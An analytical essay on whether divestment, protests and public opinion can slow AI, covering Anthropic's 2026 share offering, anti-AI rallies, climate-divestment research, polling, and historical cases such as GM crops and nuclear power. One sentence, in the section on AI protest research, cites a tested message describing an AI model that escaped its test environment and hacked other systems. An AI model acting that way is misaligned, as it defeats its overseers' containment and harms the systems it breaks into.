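Many investors who were wary of AI in 2026 thought the shares were too expensive or made up too much of their portfolios. These investors can move far more money than moral objectors, but anyone who wants AI to slow down cannot rely on them. They will buy again if the price falls far enough, while somebody who thinks the business is wrong has no reason to return at any price. A fund worried about concentration may not even need to sell. If AI companies make up 49 per cent of its shares and it wants no more than 40, a fall of about 31 per cent in AI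 shares gets it there.

Some investors who sell one kind of AI share put the money into another. WGCU reported that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, said the firm had cut its holdings in AI infrastructure. In the same talk, he called Anthropic's offering one of the best ways to invest in AI applications. A count of funds that had cut their exposure to chipmakers or data centres might include Altimeter, even though Gerstner was enthusiastic about the developer that campaigners wanted investors to avoid.

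The campaigners combined the two kinds of objection. Their petition began with the dangers of developing AI too quickly, but Jonathan Westin, the organiser of Stop Funding Billionaires, compared Anthropic to the banks of the 2008 financial crisis and called the boom in technology shares a "shell game". An activist from the group told Common Dreams that teachers and firefighters would pay for the losses if the bubble burst. Warning of financial losses is a sensible way to appeal to pension trustees, who have a legal duty to protect their members' savings and may not be free to act on moral grounds. But it gives them no reason to avoid the shares if they do well.

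Investors with social goals also disagree about how to treat a company that presents itself as more careful than its rivals. *Voice Through Divestment* cites work by Alex Edmans and colleagues, who argue that investors should favour the best companies in a harmful industry, because a company they have permanently excluded gains nothing by improving. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly argues that if his company succeeds while making the right choices on safety, others will follow. The Center for AI Safety responds that Anthropic no longer deserves special treatment. It points out that the company dropped its promise to pause even if others did not, and says that it lobbied to weaken safety bills. This disagreement makes a broad boycott harder to organise, because some of the investors who worry most about AI may see buying Anthropic's shares as the responsible choice.

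Most pension savers will never make that choice, because index funds buy shares for them automatically. Elizabeth Parisian of the American Association of University Professors warned that workers would own Anthropic shares within weeks of the offering, and Infobae reports that several indexes can add a large new company after five trading days. Vanguard estimated that Anthropic would at first make up only 0.05 to 0.15 per cent of its fund covering the whole American market, because the public could trade only 5 to 7 per cent of the company's shares. Someone with $200,000 in the fund would own $100 to $300 of Anthropic, and probably has tens of thousands of dollars in other AI-related companies.

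Index funds buy these shares from other investors after trading begins, so none of their money goes to Anthropic. They can still help the company indirectly, since investors will pay more in an offering if they know that index funds will soon be buying. Changing an index's rules could therefore matter more than persuading pension funds one at a time. In June 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices decided to keep its rule that a company must trade for 12 months and make a profit before it can join the S&P 500. Infobae reports that Anthropic's recent loss would keep it out until at least late 2027. The rule is unrelated to the dangers of AI, but it will delay purchases by funds that track the index most widely used in American retirement plans.

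## Does pressure change public debate, and does the debate change policy?

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the call for a boycott, but campaigners also wanted people to hear their case. Pressure can change policy through public debate only if journalists report a campaign, people who follow the news change their minds or at least start to care more, and politicians respond. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately, in the case of fossil fuels, and the evidence is weaker for each successive step.

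### 42,000 newspaper articles

In 1984, the sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more extreme wing changes support for its moderate wing. The effect is negative when the public judges the whole movement by its extremists, as when activists who ram whaling ships damage the reputation of every environmental group. It is positive when the extremists make the moderates look sensible by comparison. Haines studied the civil rights movement, where Martin Luther King Jr. seemed too radical to most white Americans until they could compare him with the more radical Malcolm X. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, joked that the combative conservationist David Brower made it easy for everyone else "to be reasonable".

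Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for the same effect in Bill McKibben's campaign against fossil fuels. They wrote in The Conversation that earlier activists had mostly wanted limits on carbon across the whole economy and had not singled out one industry as the villain. McKibben called the fossil-fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One". Schifeling and Hoffman used software to analyse about 42,000 articles on climate change that 300 newspapers published between 2011 and 2015.

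*The McKibben effect* (Roberts, 2017) describes Schifeling and Hoffman's analysis in three steps. They first measured how prominent McKibben, his organisation 350.org and divestment became. They then traced how the demand for divestment separated from the people who first made it and entered the general debate. Finally, they looked at what happened to the other issues. To do this, they drew a network of the people and issues in the articles and scored each by its eigenvector centrality, which is high for an issue that appears alongside other high-scoring issues.

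Until the middle of 2012, liberal and conservative positions on climate change were about equally central to the debate, and divestment was marginal. By 2013, divestment and the liberal issues dominated. Their centrality fell from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed above its old level. The centrality scores of the liberal issues rose by 97 per cent on average, and that of a carbon tax by 134 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. Business publications such as The Economist and Bloomberg took up the terms "stranded assets" and "unburnable carbon", which refer to fuel reserves that companies may never be able to sell. An argument that students had made on moral grounds thus reached investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England as a warning about financial risk.

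These results show that the debate changed while the campaign was growing, but not that the campaign changed it. Schifeling and Hoffman had no similar country without a divestment movement to compare with the United States, and other events could have had the same effect. Severe weather and "carbon pollution" were among the issues that became more central. Hurricane Sandy flooded New York in October 2012, and President Obama used the phrase "carbon pollution" in 2013 when he announced plans to limit emissions from power plants. The financial language was also older than the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a London research group, published a report on unburnable carbon in 2011, and McKibben took his figure for the world's reserves from its work. He brought the idea to far more people, but some of them would probably have heard of it anyway.

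The scoring method may also exaggerate the effect. If reporters writing about divestment add a sentence on carbon taxes, the carbon tax's score rises because it is now linked to a topic whose score is rising, even if nobody has written a new article about carbon taxes. A topic can also be central without being popular, since journalists may mention a tax because politicians are attacking it.

Schifeling and Hoffman also compared the campaign with Naomi Klein's *This Changes Everything*, a 2014 book that blamed capitalism for climate change and had much less influence on the debate. They suggest that a radical idea spreads only if people closer to the mainstream can restate it in their own terms, as bankers did with stranded assets. That is plausible, but the difference may owe as much to organisation as to the ideas, since McKibben's campaign had organised students at many colleges and Klein's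 argument came in a book.

### How universities answered

In *Framing divestment*, Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) studied a longer period of coverage. They collected 3,474 articles about university divestment published between January 2012 and June 2021, a quarter of them in student newspapers. They split the articles into 113,638 sentences and counted how often words for certain people, such as "student" or "trustee", appeared in the same sentence as words for certain policies and arguments.

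Among sentences that mentioned university leaders and a policy, 8 per cent were about milder alternatives to divestment (carbon neutrality or "responsible investing"), compared with 4 per cent for students. Leaders also appeared alongside financial arguments more often than students did. Leaders who agreed to divest usually gave both moral and financial reasons, while those who refused tended to give only financial ones. McGill University in Montreal rejected divestment for the third time and offered to cut the carbon footprint of its investments instead. Cornell announced a carbon neutrality target the day before a planned protest, and one activist suspected that the timing was deliberate.

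The statistical links are weak. The association between the people and the policies mentioned in a sentence was only 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. The word lists are also crude, because Dordi and colleagues counted "climate" as a moral word, so a sentence about climate risk to a pension fund would count as both moral and financial. They did not separate successful campaigns from failed ones, so we can't tell from their counts which arguments worked. Their examples give some hints about what worked. Students at the University of Guelph in Ontario had campaigned for years on moral grounds, but found the economic case most persuasive in 2020, when oil prices had collapsed. At Tufts University, near Boston, 74 per cent of students voting in a referendum supported divestment, but administrators agreed to meet the campaigners only after a three-day sit-in.

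AI companies, like the universities, can respond to demands for a pause by offering something milder, such as a safety policy or research on job losses.

### Do readers change their minds?

A rise in coverage matters more if it persuades people. In 2021, political scientists ran four online experiments with about 3,900 people to test whether news of divestment changes people's views. They published their predictions in advance, so they could not choose a favourable result afterwards. They expected news of divestment to make people think worse of fossil-fuel companies, worry more about the climate and support stronger policies.

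In the first three experiments, 1,629 Americans, 711 Indians and 575 South Africans read a mock news article about 1,000 organisations that were considering whether to sell their fossil-fuel investments. The researchers randomly varied whether the article ended with the organisations deciding to sell or deciding not to. They also varied whether selling would be expensive, and whether the group consisted only of universities and environmental charities or also included churches and businesses, because a costly decision by unexpected organisations ought to be more convincing. In the fourth experiment, 1,030 Americans saw a real 350.org campaign video, its transcript, the strongest version of the article, or nothing.

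Participants then said whether they supported eight policies, including taxes, regulations and international agreements. In none of the four experiments did news of divestment produce a statistically significant increase in support. Neither the cost of selling nor the variety of the sellers made a difference. The researchers found some significant effects after adjusting for participants' characteristics, but these were tiny, such as 0.07 points on a five-point scale in India. The participants had taken in the news, because those who read that the organisations had sold were more likely to say that divestment was becoming common.

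The experiments are good evidence that reading about divestment or watching a short film doesn't lead ordinary people to support climate policy, but they are weaker evidence against small effects. With about 700 people in each group, as in the first experiment, chance alone can move measured support for a single policy by five percentage points. Averaging across eight policies reduces the noise, but the experiments could still have missed an effect of one or two points, especially in the smaller Indian and South African samples.

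Repeated news from many sources might also change opinions more than one article does, and a famous university might impress people more than 1,000 unnamed organisations. Most people had also made up their minds about climate change long before 2021. A review of 76 experiments that tried various ways of changing climate attitudes found that they generally worked but typically had small effects. Opinions about AI are newer and less tied to party loyalty, so they may be easier to change.

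These results are compatible with the newspaper study, since a campaign can change what journalists and central bankers discuss without persuading the average reader. It can also recruit people who later organise larger protests. An experiment on randomly chosen members of the public would not detect either effect. If divestment works, it probably works through a small number of influential or highly committed people.

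### When protesters go further

Experiments on more disruptive protest have produced mixed results. In six experiments on several movements, extreme actions such as blocking traffic or damaging property typically reduced support for the movement. Climate protest may be different. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments in which people felt less sympathy for extreme protesters than for moderate ones and supported their group less. But in the second experiment, reading about the extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it.

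A radical group may lose popularity while its cause gains. Kane (2025) calls the evidence on radical flanks mixed, but cites two 2024 experiments in which a radical flank could increase support for moderate groups and reduce it for radical ones. Participants read a made-up newspaper article about a movement that was peaceful, violent, or peaceful with a violent wing. One movement wanted more sustainable food at a British university, and the other opposed fracking in the United States.

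Something similar seems to have happened outside the laboratory in 2022, when the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, the motorway around London. The share of British adults who said they supported Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation, then rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to feel closer to Friends of the Earth. Other news could explain part of the rise, since there was no similar country without the protests for comparison, but the result fits the experiments.

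*Do Words Matter* (2026) notes that many earlier experiments described radical protests in neutral terms, whereas real reports are often hostile. Another British project avoided this problem by showing people 100 real news articles about disruptive environmental protests. According to *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, the effects were weak, and public support for environmental policies fell overall during the same period. The protests may have slowed that decline, but they did not reverse it.

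### From debate to law

The carbon tax gained more than the average liberal issue in Schifeling and Hoffman's network, but it never became federal law. Even in Washington State, where Democrats usually win, voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a similar fee in 2018. The large climate law that Congress passed in 2022 relied on clean energy subsidies instead. The New Atlantis' *How Bill McKibben Lost the Plot*, a hostile account, describes how the Trump administration and Congress then began dismantling it. They also obstructed wind and solar power with permits and targeted taxes, which environmentalists had long used against fossil fuels. Any gains the campaign had made in the newspapers by 2015 did not protect these policies ten years later.

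Protest could also influence policy through regulators. Grandy and Hiatt note that most of what researchers know about radical flanks comes from campaigns to influence elected politicians. They studied nearly 800 applications to the American energy regulator for hydroelectric licences between 1987 and 2019. Environmental and community groups had opposed many of them. The University of Arkansas's *The Business and Politics of Radical Protest* reports that most applicants eventually got their licence and that only 5 per cent withdrew or were refused. That figure understates the influence of protest if regulators attached costly conditions to the licences, or if developers avoided rivers where they expected trouble. But it suggests that opponents seldom stop a project outright, even when they have a formal chance to object to each one.

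### Letters, hunger strikes and rallies against AI

The best-known appeal to slow AI came in March 2023, when an open letter urged all laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. More than 1,100 people had signed it, according to *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025). No leading laboratory announced a pause, and several released more capable models within the year.

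The letter may have had more effect on the debate. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* described the idea of slowing AI as "practically taboo" within the technology industry in early 2023. Five months later, pollsters were asking voters about it, and 72 per cent were in favour. But ChatGPT had come out only four months before the letter, and it had given people plenty of other reasons to worry. Without a comparable poll from before the letter, nobody can tell how many voters the letter persuaded.

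A second statement, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Developers carried on, and the statement's effect on opinion and legislation is unclear. It may have mostly publicized a view that many people already held. In September 2023, 63 per cent of American voters said regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*.

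Three men went on hunger strike outside AI companies in September 2025. Guido Reichstadter, the founder of Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that it stop developing advanced AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, made a smaller demand outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive to say that the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading developers also stopped. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025) reported that Trazzi ended his strike on the advice of two doctors after fainting, while the third striker, Denys Sheremet, continued in London.

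Some people who share the strikers' fears thought the tactic was a mistake. They argued that a hunger strike works when the target can either grant a fair demand or look like a villain for refusing, and that no company would abandon its main business for a few strikers. Trazzi's demand suits the tactic better than Reichstadter's, because a conditional promise would not have required DeepMind to do anything unless its rivals made the same promise. A year later, the heads of some AI companies were calling for slower development, but Anthropic's chief executive gave other reasons for it.

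Protesters held two rallies at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the company's first day of trading. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported a crowd of about a hundred people in the rain. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* reported that former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke at the first rally, which called for an end to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. At noon, members of Stop AI sat in front of the entrance, and police arrested four of them. Stop AI had also protested there two days earlier, with a song about privacy and the AI race, according to KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026).

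The protests had no visible effect on the share sale, and some protesters weren't trying to affect it. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said it "literally doesn't matter" whether people invested, because the aim was to ban recursive self-improvement, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. That demand is narrower than a general pause and may be easier for moderates to adopt. Anthropic acknowledges in its own prospectus that it would be unsafe to let AI systems design the next generation unsupervised. If Schifeling and Hoffman are right about why McKibben's ideas spread and Klein's did not, this gives the protesters an advantage. But the company can agree with the principle and argue that its engineers are still supervising.

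A hundred people got a lot of attention that day, though reporters were already covering the share offering. *Go Mobilize*, a study of what AI protesters can learn from the campaign against genetically modified food, argues that small protests in both movements have won coverage out of proportion to their size, and that AI protesters mainly lack political allies. However, a participant in another event that year found that it strengthened the group's solidarity but attracted little outside attention (*Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, 2026).

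Protesters against AI also disagree about what is wrong with it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account of a February 2026 march by someone who joined because they believed superintelligence would kill everyone, but who considered some other marchers' concerns, such as data centres' water use, "dumb". A broad coalition can draw more protesters, but politicians may satisfy much of it with rules on water or deepfakes that don't restrict the most advanced models.

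Violence could produce a negative radical flank effect. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat purportedly made by an activist. The activist was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, and both Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, condemned violence. The suspect in a 2026 attack had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI condemned the attack but that some opponents of AI celebrated it. Opponents of regulation can use such episodes against people who had nothing to do with them. Most Americans still thought AI was developing too fast in the autumn of 2026, so any damage to the cause was too small to end its majority support.

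There is little experimental evidence on AI protest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest, but it tested messages rather than protests. The polling firm asked groups of conservatives and liberals to register their reactions as they listened. Both sides responded well to a story that began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. The study had no comparison group that heard nothing, and a good reaction during a session may not last.

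### What Americans say about slowing AI

Polls consistently find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the choices pollsters offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported a survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The table compares that survey with the 2023 poll that Vox reported and one from The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

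| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Slow AI down, or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance quickly despite mistakes | 77% get it right, 23% advance |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right, or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The 2025 poll paired slowness with getting things right, which makes slowness sound attractive. Respondents to the 2026 poll could say the pace was about right, so its lower figure doesn't mean that Americans had become keener on fast progress. People who say AI is moving "too fast" also don't necessarily support any particular way of slowing it.

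Many people also have preferences about AI that are hard to reconcile. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI altogether and that people generally preferred to slow it down. But most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Unless China slows down too, a politician can cite the same survey for or against a slowdown.

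Many of the protesters are motivated by different dangers from the ones that worry the public most. In a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026, 73 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, but only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* also reports that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, while 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. Someone in both groups might support a law to protect workers but object to one that delayed a product they liked.

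### How much voters care

An opinion influences policy mainly when people are prepared to vote on it. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 per cent of registered voters said AI was very important to their vote in the November elections. That put it 11th of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size and scope of the federal government. The economy came first with 84 per cent. The 44 per cent overstates AI's importance to voters because they could call any number of issues very important, and the percentages imply that the average voter chose about eight. When pollsters asked voters on election day to name a single issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). Voters have firmer views on data centres near their homes, and 61 per cent told Pew that they disliked politicians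 who supported these centres.

Most Americans already want slower AI, so protesters need to make the issue a higher priority for people more than they need to change minds. The divestment experiments mainly measured support for policies, so they are less informative about priorities. Research on American protests about race is more encouraging because it has linked them to a rise in the share of people who call race relations the country's biggest problem. Campaigners for an AI pause say that a member of the European Parliament told them she agreed but could not act without public support.

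American politicians have risked little by ignoring the majority. The AP-NORC poll found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party was better on AI, so unhappy voters had no obvious reason to switch. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown for fear of helping China. In September 2026, he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. In the 2023 poll that found 72 per cent in favour of slowing AI, 82 per cent of voters said they didn't trust AI companies to police themselves.

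## Did public opposition slow earlier technologies?

Most Americans want slower AI development, but politicians have been able to ignore them. Opponents of some earlier technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified food, which are both on Katja Grace's list, were much more successful. These cases are encouraging for AI's critics only if the opposition caused the delay, and several of the technologies also had commercial or technical problems.

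### Genetically modified crops in Europe

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have inserted or altered, for example to make it survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it. The area American farmers planted with GM seeds grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, according to *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*. Large farming interests in France and Britain wanted the seeds too, but environmental and consumer groups opposed them, as did newspapers, chefs and Prince Charles later.

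Public concern grew after several events that had little to do with whether GM food was safe. In March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with mad cow disease. American GM soybeans reached Europe later that year, unlabelled and mixed with ordinary ones. Reporters covered them heavily, although they made up only about 2 per cent of the American harvest. In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Monsanto, the leading seller of GM seeds, spent $1.6 million in 1998 on advertising to reassure the public in Britain and France, but the share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GM organisms rose from 44 to 51 per cent during the campaign.

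British supermarkets soon yielded to public opposition to genetically modified (GM) ingredients. The frozen-food chain Iceland acted in 1998, and Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's promised in March 1999 to remove GM ingredients from their own brands. By the end of April, when Tesco and the manufacturer Unilever followed, every major British chain had a policy against GM ingredients, according to Farmers Weekly's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999).

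Only one in four Tesco shoppers had asked the store to remove GM ingredients. But Farmers Weekly's *Now Big Guns say No to GM* reported that, according to the store's technical director, customers saw no new benefits in GM products. If a quarter of shoppers object to an ingredient and the rest don't care, a shop could lose a quarter of its customers by selling it and none by removing it. The main attraction of GM products for shoppers was price. A GM tomato purée had sold for about 18 per cent less than the ordinary kind, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?*, but the shops stopped stocking it.

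National governments had even more power than the supermarkets. Under European Union law, a company needed EU-wide approval for a GM crop, but any government could object, and could temporarily ban an approved crop at home. The EU authorised 18 GM organisms after the law took effect in 1991, but none under that law after October 1998, according to Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004). In June 1999, five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until stricter rules were in place. They held 30 of the 87 votes among ministers, enough to prevent the majority needed for approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops when ministers failed to decide, as it had with a Swiss company's maize in 1996, but it chose not to.

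The EU's freeze on approving genetically modified (GM) products lasted five years and seven months, until the Commission authorised a GM sweetcorn in May 2004. No law imposed the freeze, and the EU denied that it existed. A World Trade Organization panel found that it did exist, and that there were undue delays in the approval of 24 of the 27 products it examined (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*).

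Research in Europe also shrank. Requests to test GM crops in fields there fell from 254 in 1998 to 61 in 2001, while American companies and researchers filed 900 to 1,100 a year, according to GMWatch's *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*. Two-thirds of large companies had cancelled at least one GM project. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* describes a survey in which researchers gave legal uncertainty as the main cause. Protesters had also destroyed trial crops and made the remaining trials more expensive to guard, but the approval freeze seems to have mattered more.

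The effect on planting has outlasted the freeze by two decades. By the end of 2015, 18 member states had opted out of growing the EU's one widely planted GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, according to Inf'OGM, a French monitoring group. The French food-safety agency ANSES reports that farmers grew 70,317 hectares of it in 2024, nearly all in Spain. American farmers planted 75.4 million hectares of GM crops that year (Seed World, *Adoption Record*, 2025), more than a thousand times as much.

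Outside Europe, GM crops kept spreading. Farmers worldwide planted a record 216 million hectares of them in 2025, and among major producers the area grew fastest in China, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*. Companies could test and sell the same seeds abroad, so Europe's campaigners did far more to block the crops' use at home than to slow their development. Europe also kept importing GM soya to feed its animals. British supermarkets had promised not to sell eggs and poultry from animals raised on GM feed, but Asda dropped the promise in 2010. By 2013 every large chain except Waitrose had done the same, and The Conversation found no sign that customers minded.

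Protectionism is a weak alternative explanation. Europe grew at most 12 per cent of the soya it used, so it had hardly any soya farmers to protect, and restricting imports made feed more expensive for its livestock farmers. A better objection is that many Europeans were suspicious of genetic engineering before the campaign began. In a 1995 survey, 39 per cent of British and 57 per cent of German consumers called it a serious health hazard, compared with 21 per cent of Americans.

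*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) concluded that the British movement against GM food effectively closed the country's market to it, while a similar American movement had a negligible effect. The paper attributes the difference largely to the organisation and culture of the two food industries. A few supermarket chains sold most of Britain's food, much of it under their own names, so campaigners needed to persuade only a few companies that cared about their reputations. The American campaign also started late. By the time it attracted much attention in 1999, GM crops were already in about 60 per cent of the food in grocery stores.

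### Nuclear power in the United States

Opponents of American nuclear power had an early success in 1964, when a utility dropped its plan for a reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, after local protests. The site was also close to the San Andreas Fault. National organisations such as Friends of the Earth later took up the cause. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but about 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York that September.

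Trevor Klee, in an entry for a contest on forecasting AI, calls the Three Mile Island accident a decisive turning point for nuclear power. He points out that the US government authorised no new reactors between 1979 and 2012, although electricity sales roughly doubled. He expects a widely publicised AI mishap to lead, in a similar way, to protests and then to regulation so heavy that it delays artificial general intelligence by decades.

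But the industry's decline had started before the accident. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only about a dozen, all later cancelled, from 1975 to 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 per cent a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and a utility that expects such growth has to double its capacity in ten years. The doubling of sales that Klee mentions took 33 years. That is growth of about 2 per cent a year, which requires only about 23 per cent more capacity after ten years. Many of the reactors on order were therefore unnecessary.

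Utilities still built coal and gas plants, so slower demand can't be the whole explanation. Nuclear plants had also become much more expensive. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by the research group AI Impacts, found that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The study attributes the increases to safety rules that regulators kept tightening, sometimes when a plant was half built.

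The effect of anti-nuclear protests depends on why regulators tightened the rules. Campaigners never defeated nuclear power in national politics, but they may have made regulators more cautious. AI Impacts couldn't establish whether activists deliberately used regulation to stop the industry or whether regulators had no incentive to see plants built. Costs also rose in most other countries after 1970, so American protesters can't be responsible for all the increase. But the increase was avoidable, since South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost.

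High costs also tend to last once an industry stops building. Nuclear plants at first became cheaper as engineers gained experience. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, rules and opposition from about 1970 led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer designs, so they learned more slowly how to make plants cheap and safe. A campaign that restricts a technology's use for a few years may therefore hold it back for much longer.

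The United States has completed only two reactors begun after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction started in 2013. Nobody knows how much of that 35-year gap to attribute to public opposition. Falling demand and rising costs probably started the decline, while opposition made a recovery harder. The older reactors kept running and still produce about a fifth of the country's electricity. Interest in building new ones has returned along with rising demand, much of it from AI. Guerra and Khlaaf reported in November 2025 that AI companies hoped to get 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.

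Opposition had a clearer effect in Italy. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, 70 to 80 per cent of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a referendum, and the country closed all four of its reactors by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected them in 2011, a few months after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

### Outdoor tests of solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. In a companion study, AI Impacts put the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Yet scientists long avoided the subject, publishing only one or two papers a year. The chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 researchers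 were publishing more than 50 a year.

Outdoor tests were harder to make acceptable. In an experiment called SCoPEx, Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of a chalky powder from a balloon 20 kilometres up and measure how it behaved. They planned to test the balloon over northern Sweden in June 2021, without releasing anything. Environmental groups objected, as did the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. The project's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight to allow public discussion, and the Swedish company due to launch the balloon pulled out. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.

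Few opponents thought the powder itself was dangerous. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) quotes the climate scientist Katharine Ricke on the "very well-founded anxiety" about what such experiments would lead to next. AI's critics make the same kind of argument when they object to a new model mainly because it will help build more powerful ones.

SCoPEx lost almost three years between its planned flight and the project's cancellation, and the test that the flight was meant to lead to never took place. It is much less certain that this delayed the use of geoengineering, since no government was planning to use it. AI Impacts argues that large countries won't deploy it until outdoor tests have shown how well it works and how risky it is. If so, blocking small tests is an effective way to block the whole technology. Opponents can also keep citing the lack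 of evidence that geoengineering is safe, which is partly due to the tests they blocked.

Geoengineering was an easy target, though. Everyone would share the benefits, so no company stood to make much money from SCoPEx. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, and government funding agencies tend to follow their advice. The norm against it also seems to be weakening as the climate gets worse. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) described signs that scientific opinion was shifting, although more than 40 experts warned in September 2025 that geoengineering was unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous.

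### Heritable human gene editing

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children. More than 100 Chinese scientists and colleagues abroad condemned the experiment almost immediately. A third child was born in 2019, and in December of that year a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

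Most of the pressure against making genetically modified babies came from scientists and ethicists, with little organised public protest. In March 2019, a group that included some of CRISPR's pioneers called for a worldwide moratorium on using it for this purpose. Many European countries had already banned the practice, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for it. China made it a crime in 2021.

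He Jiankui showed in 2018 that babies could be born from gene-edited embryos, but in the years that followed no clinic openly offered the procedure. That suggests a delay of at least several years, though doctors had reasons to wait besides public opposition. CRISPR could cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of an embryo's cells. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease could also avoid doing so by having embryos tested and choosing a healthy one. Researchers have studied this case less thoroughly than some others as an example of restraint, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering among the plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

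The norm against creating gene-edited babies did not stop He Jiankui, who worked largely in secret. It probably deterred others, who saw him lose his job and go to prison. Opponents could tolerate one violation because it affected three children and did not make another inevitable.

### How researchers choose their examples

These four technologies are well-known examples partly because people restrained them, so they can't show how often opposition succeeds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that campaigners seriously opposed 200 technologies and stopped ten. A book about those ten would make opposition look powerful, although it failed 95 per cent of the time. Nobody has compiled the full list of seriously opposed technologies needed to calculate the real success rate.

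AI Impacts found the cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming, asking other people and searching for examples of resistance, then picked promising ones to study. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint can work, but it leaves out cases where resistance failed. In vitro fertilisation is now routine, though many people objected to it when the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. Leading biologists called for a halt to some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, but research resumed under safety rules within a few years and became the basis of a large industry.

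Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many of them need more investigation. He argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that the historical record can make restraint look rarer than it was. People remember the weapons that armies built, but a weapon that officials considered and rejected may appear only in a footnote, and some decisions left no public record.

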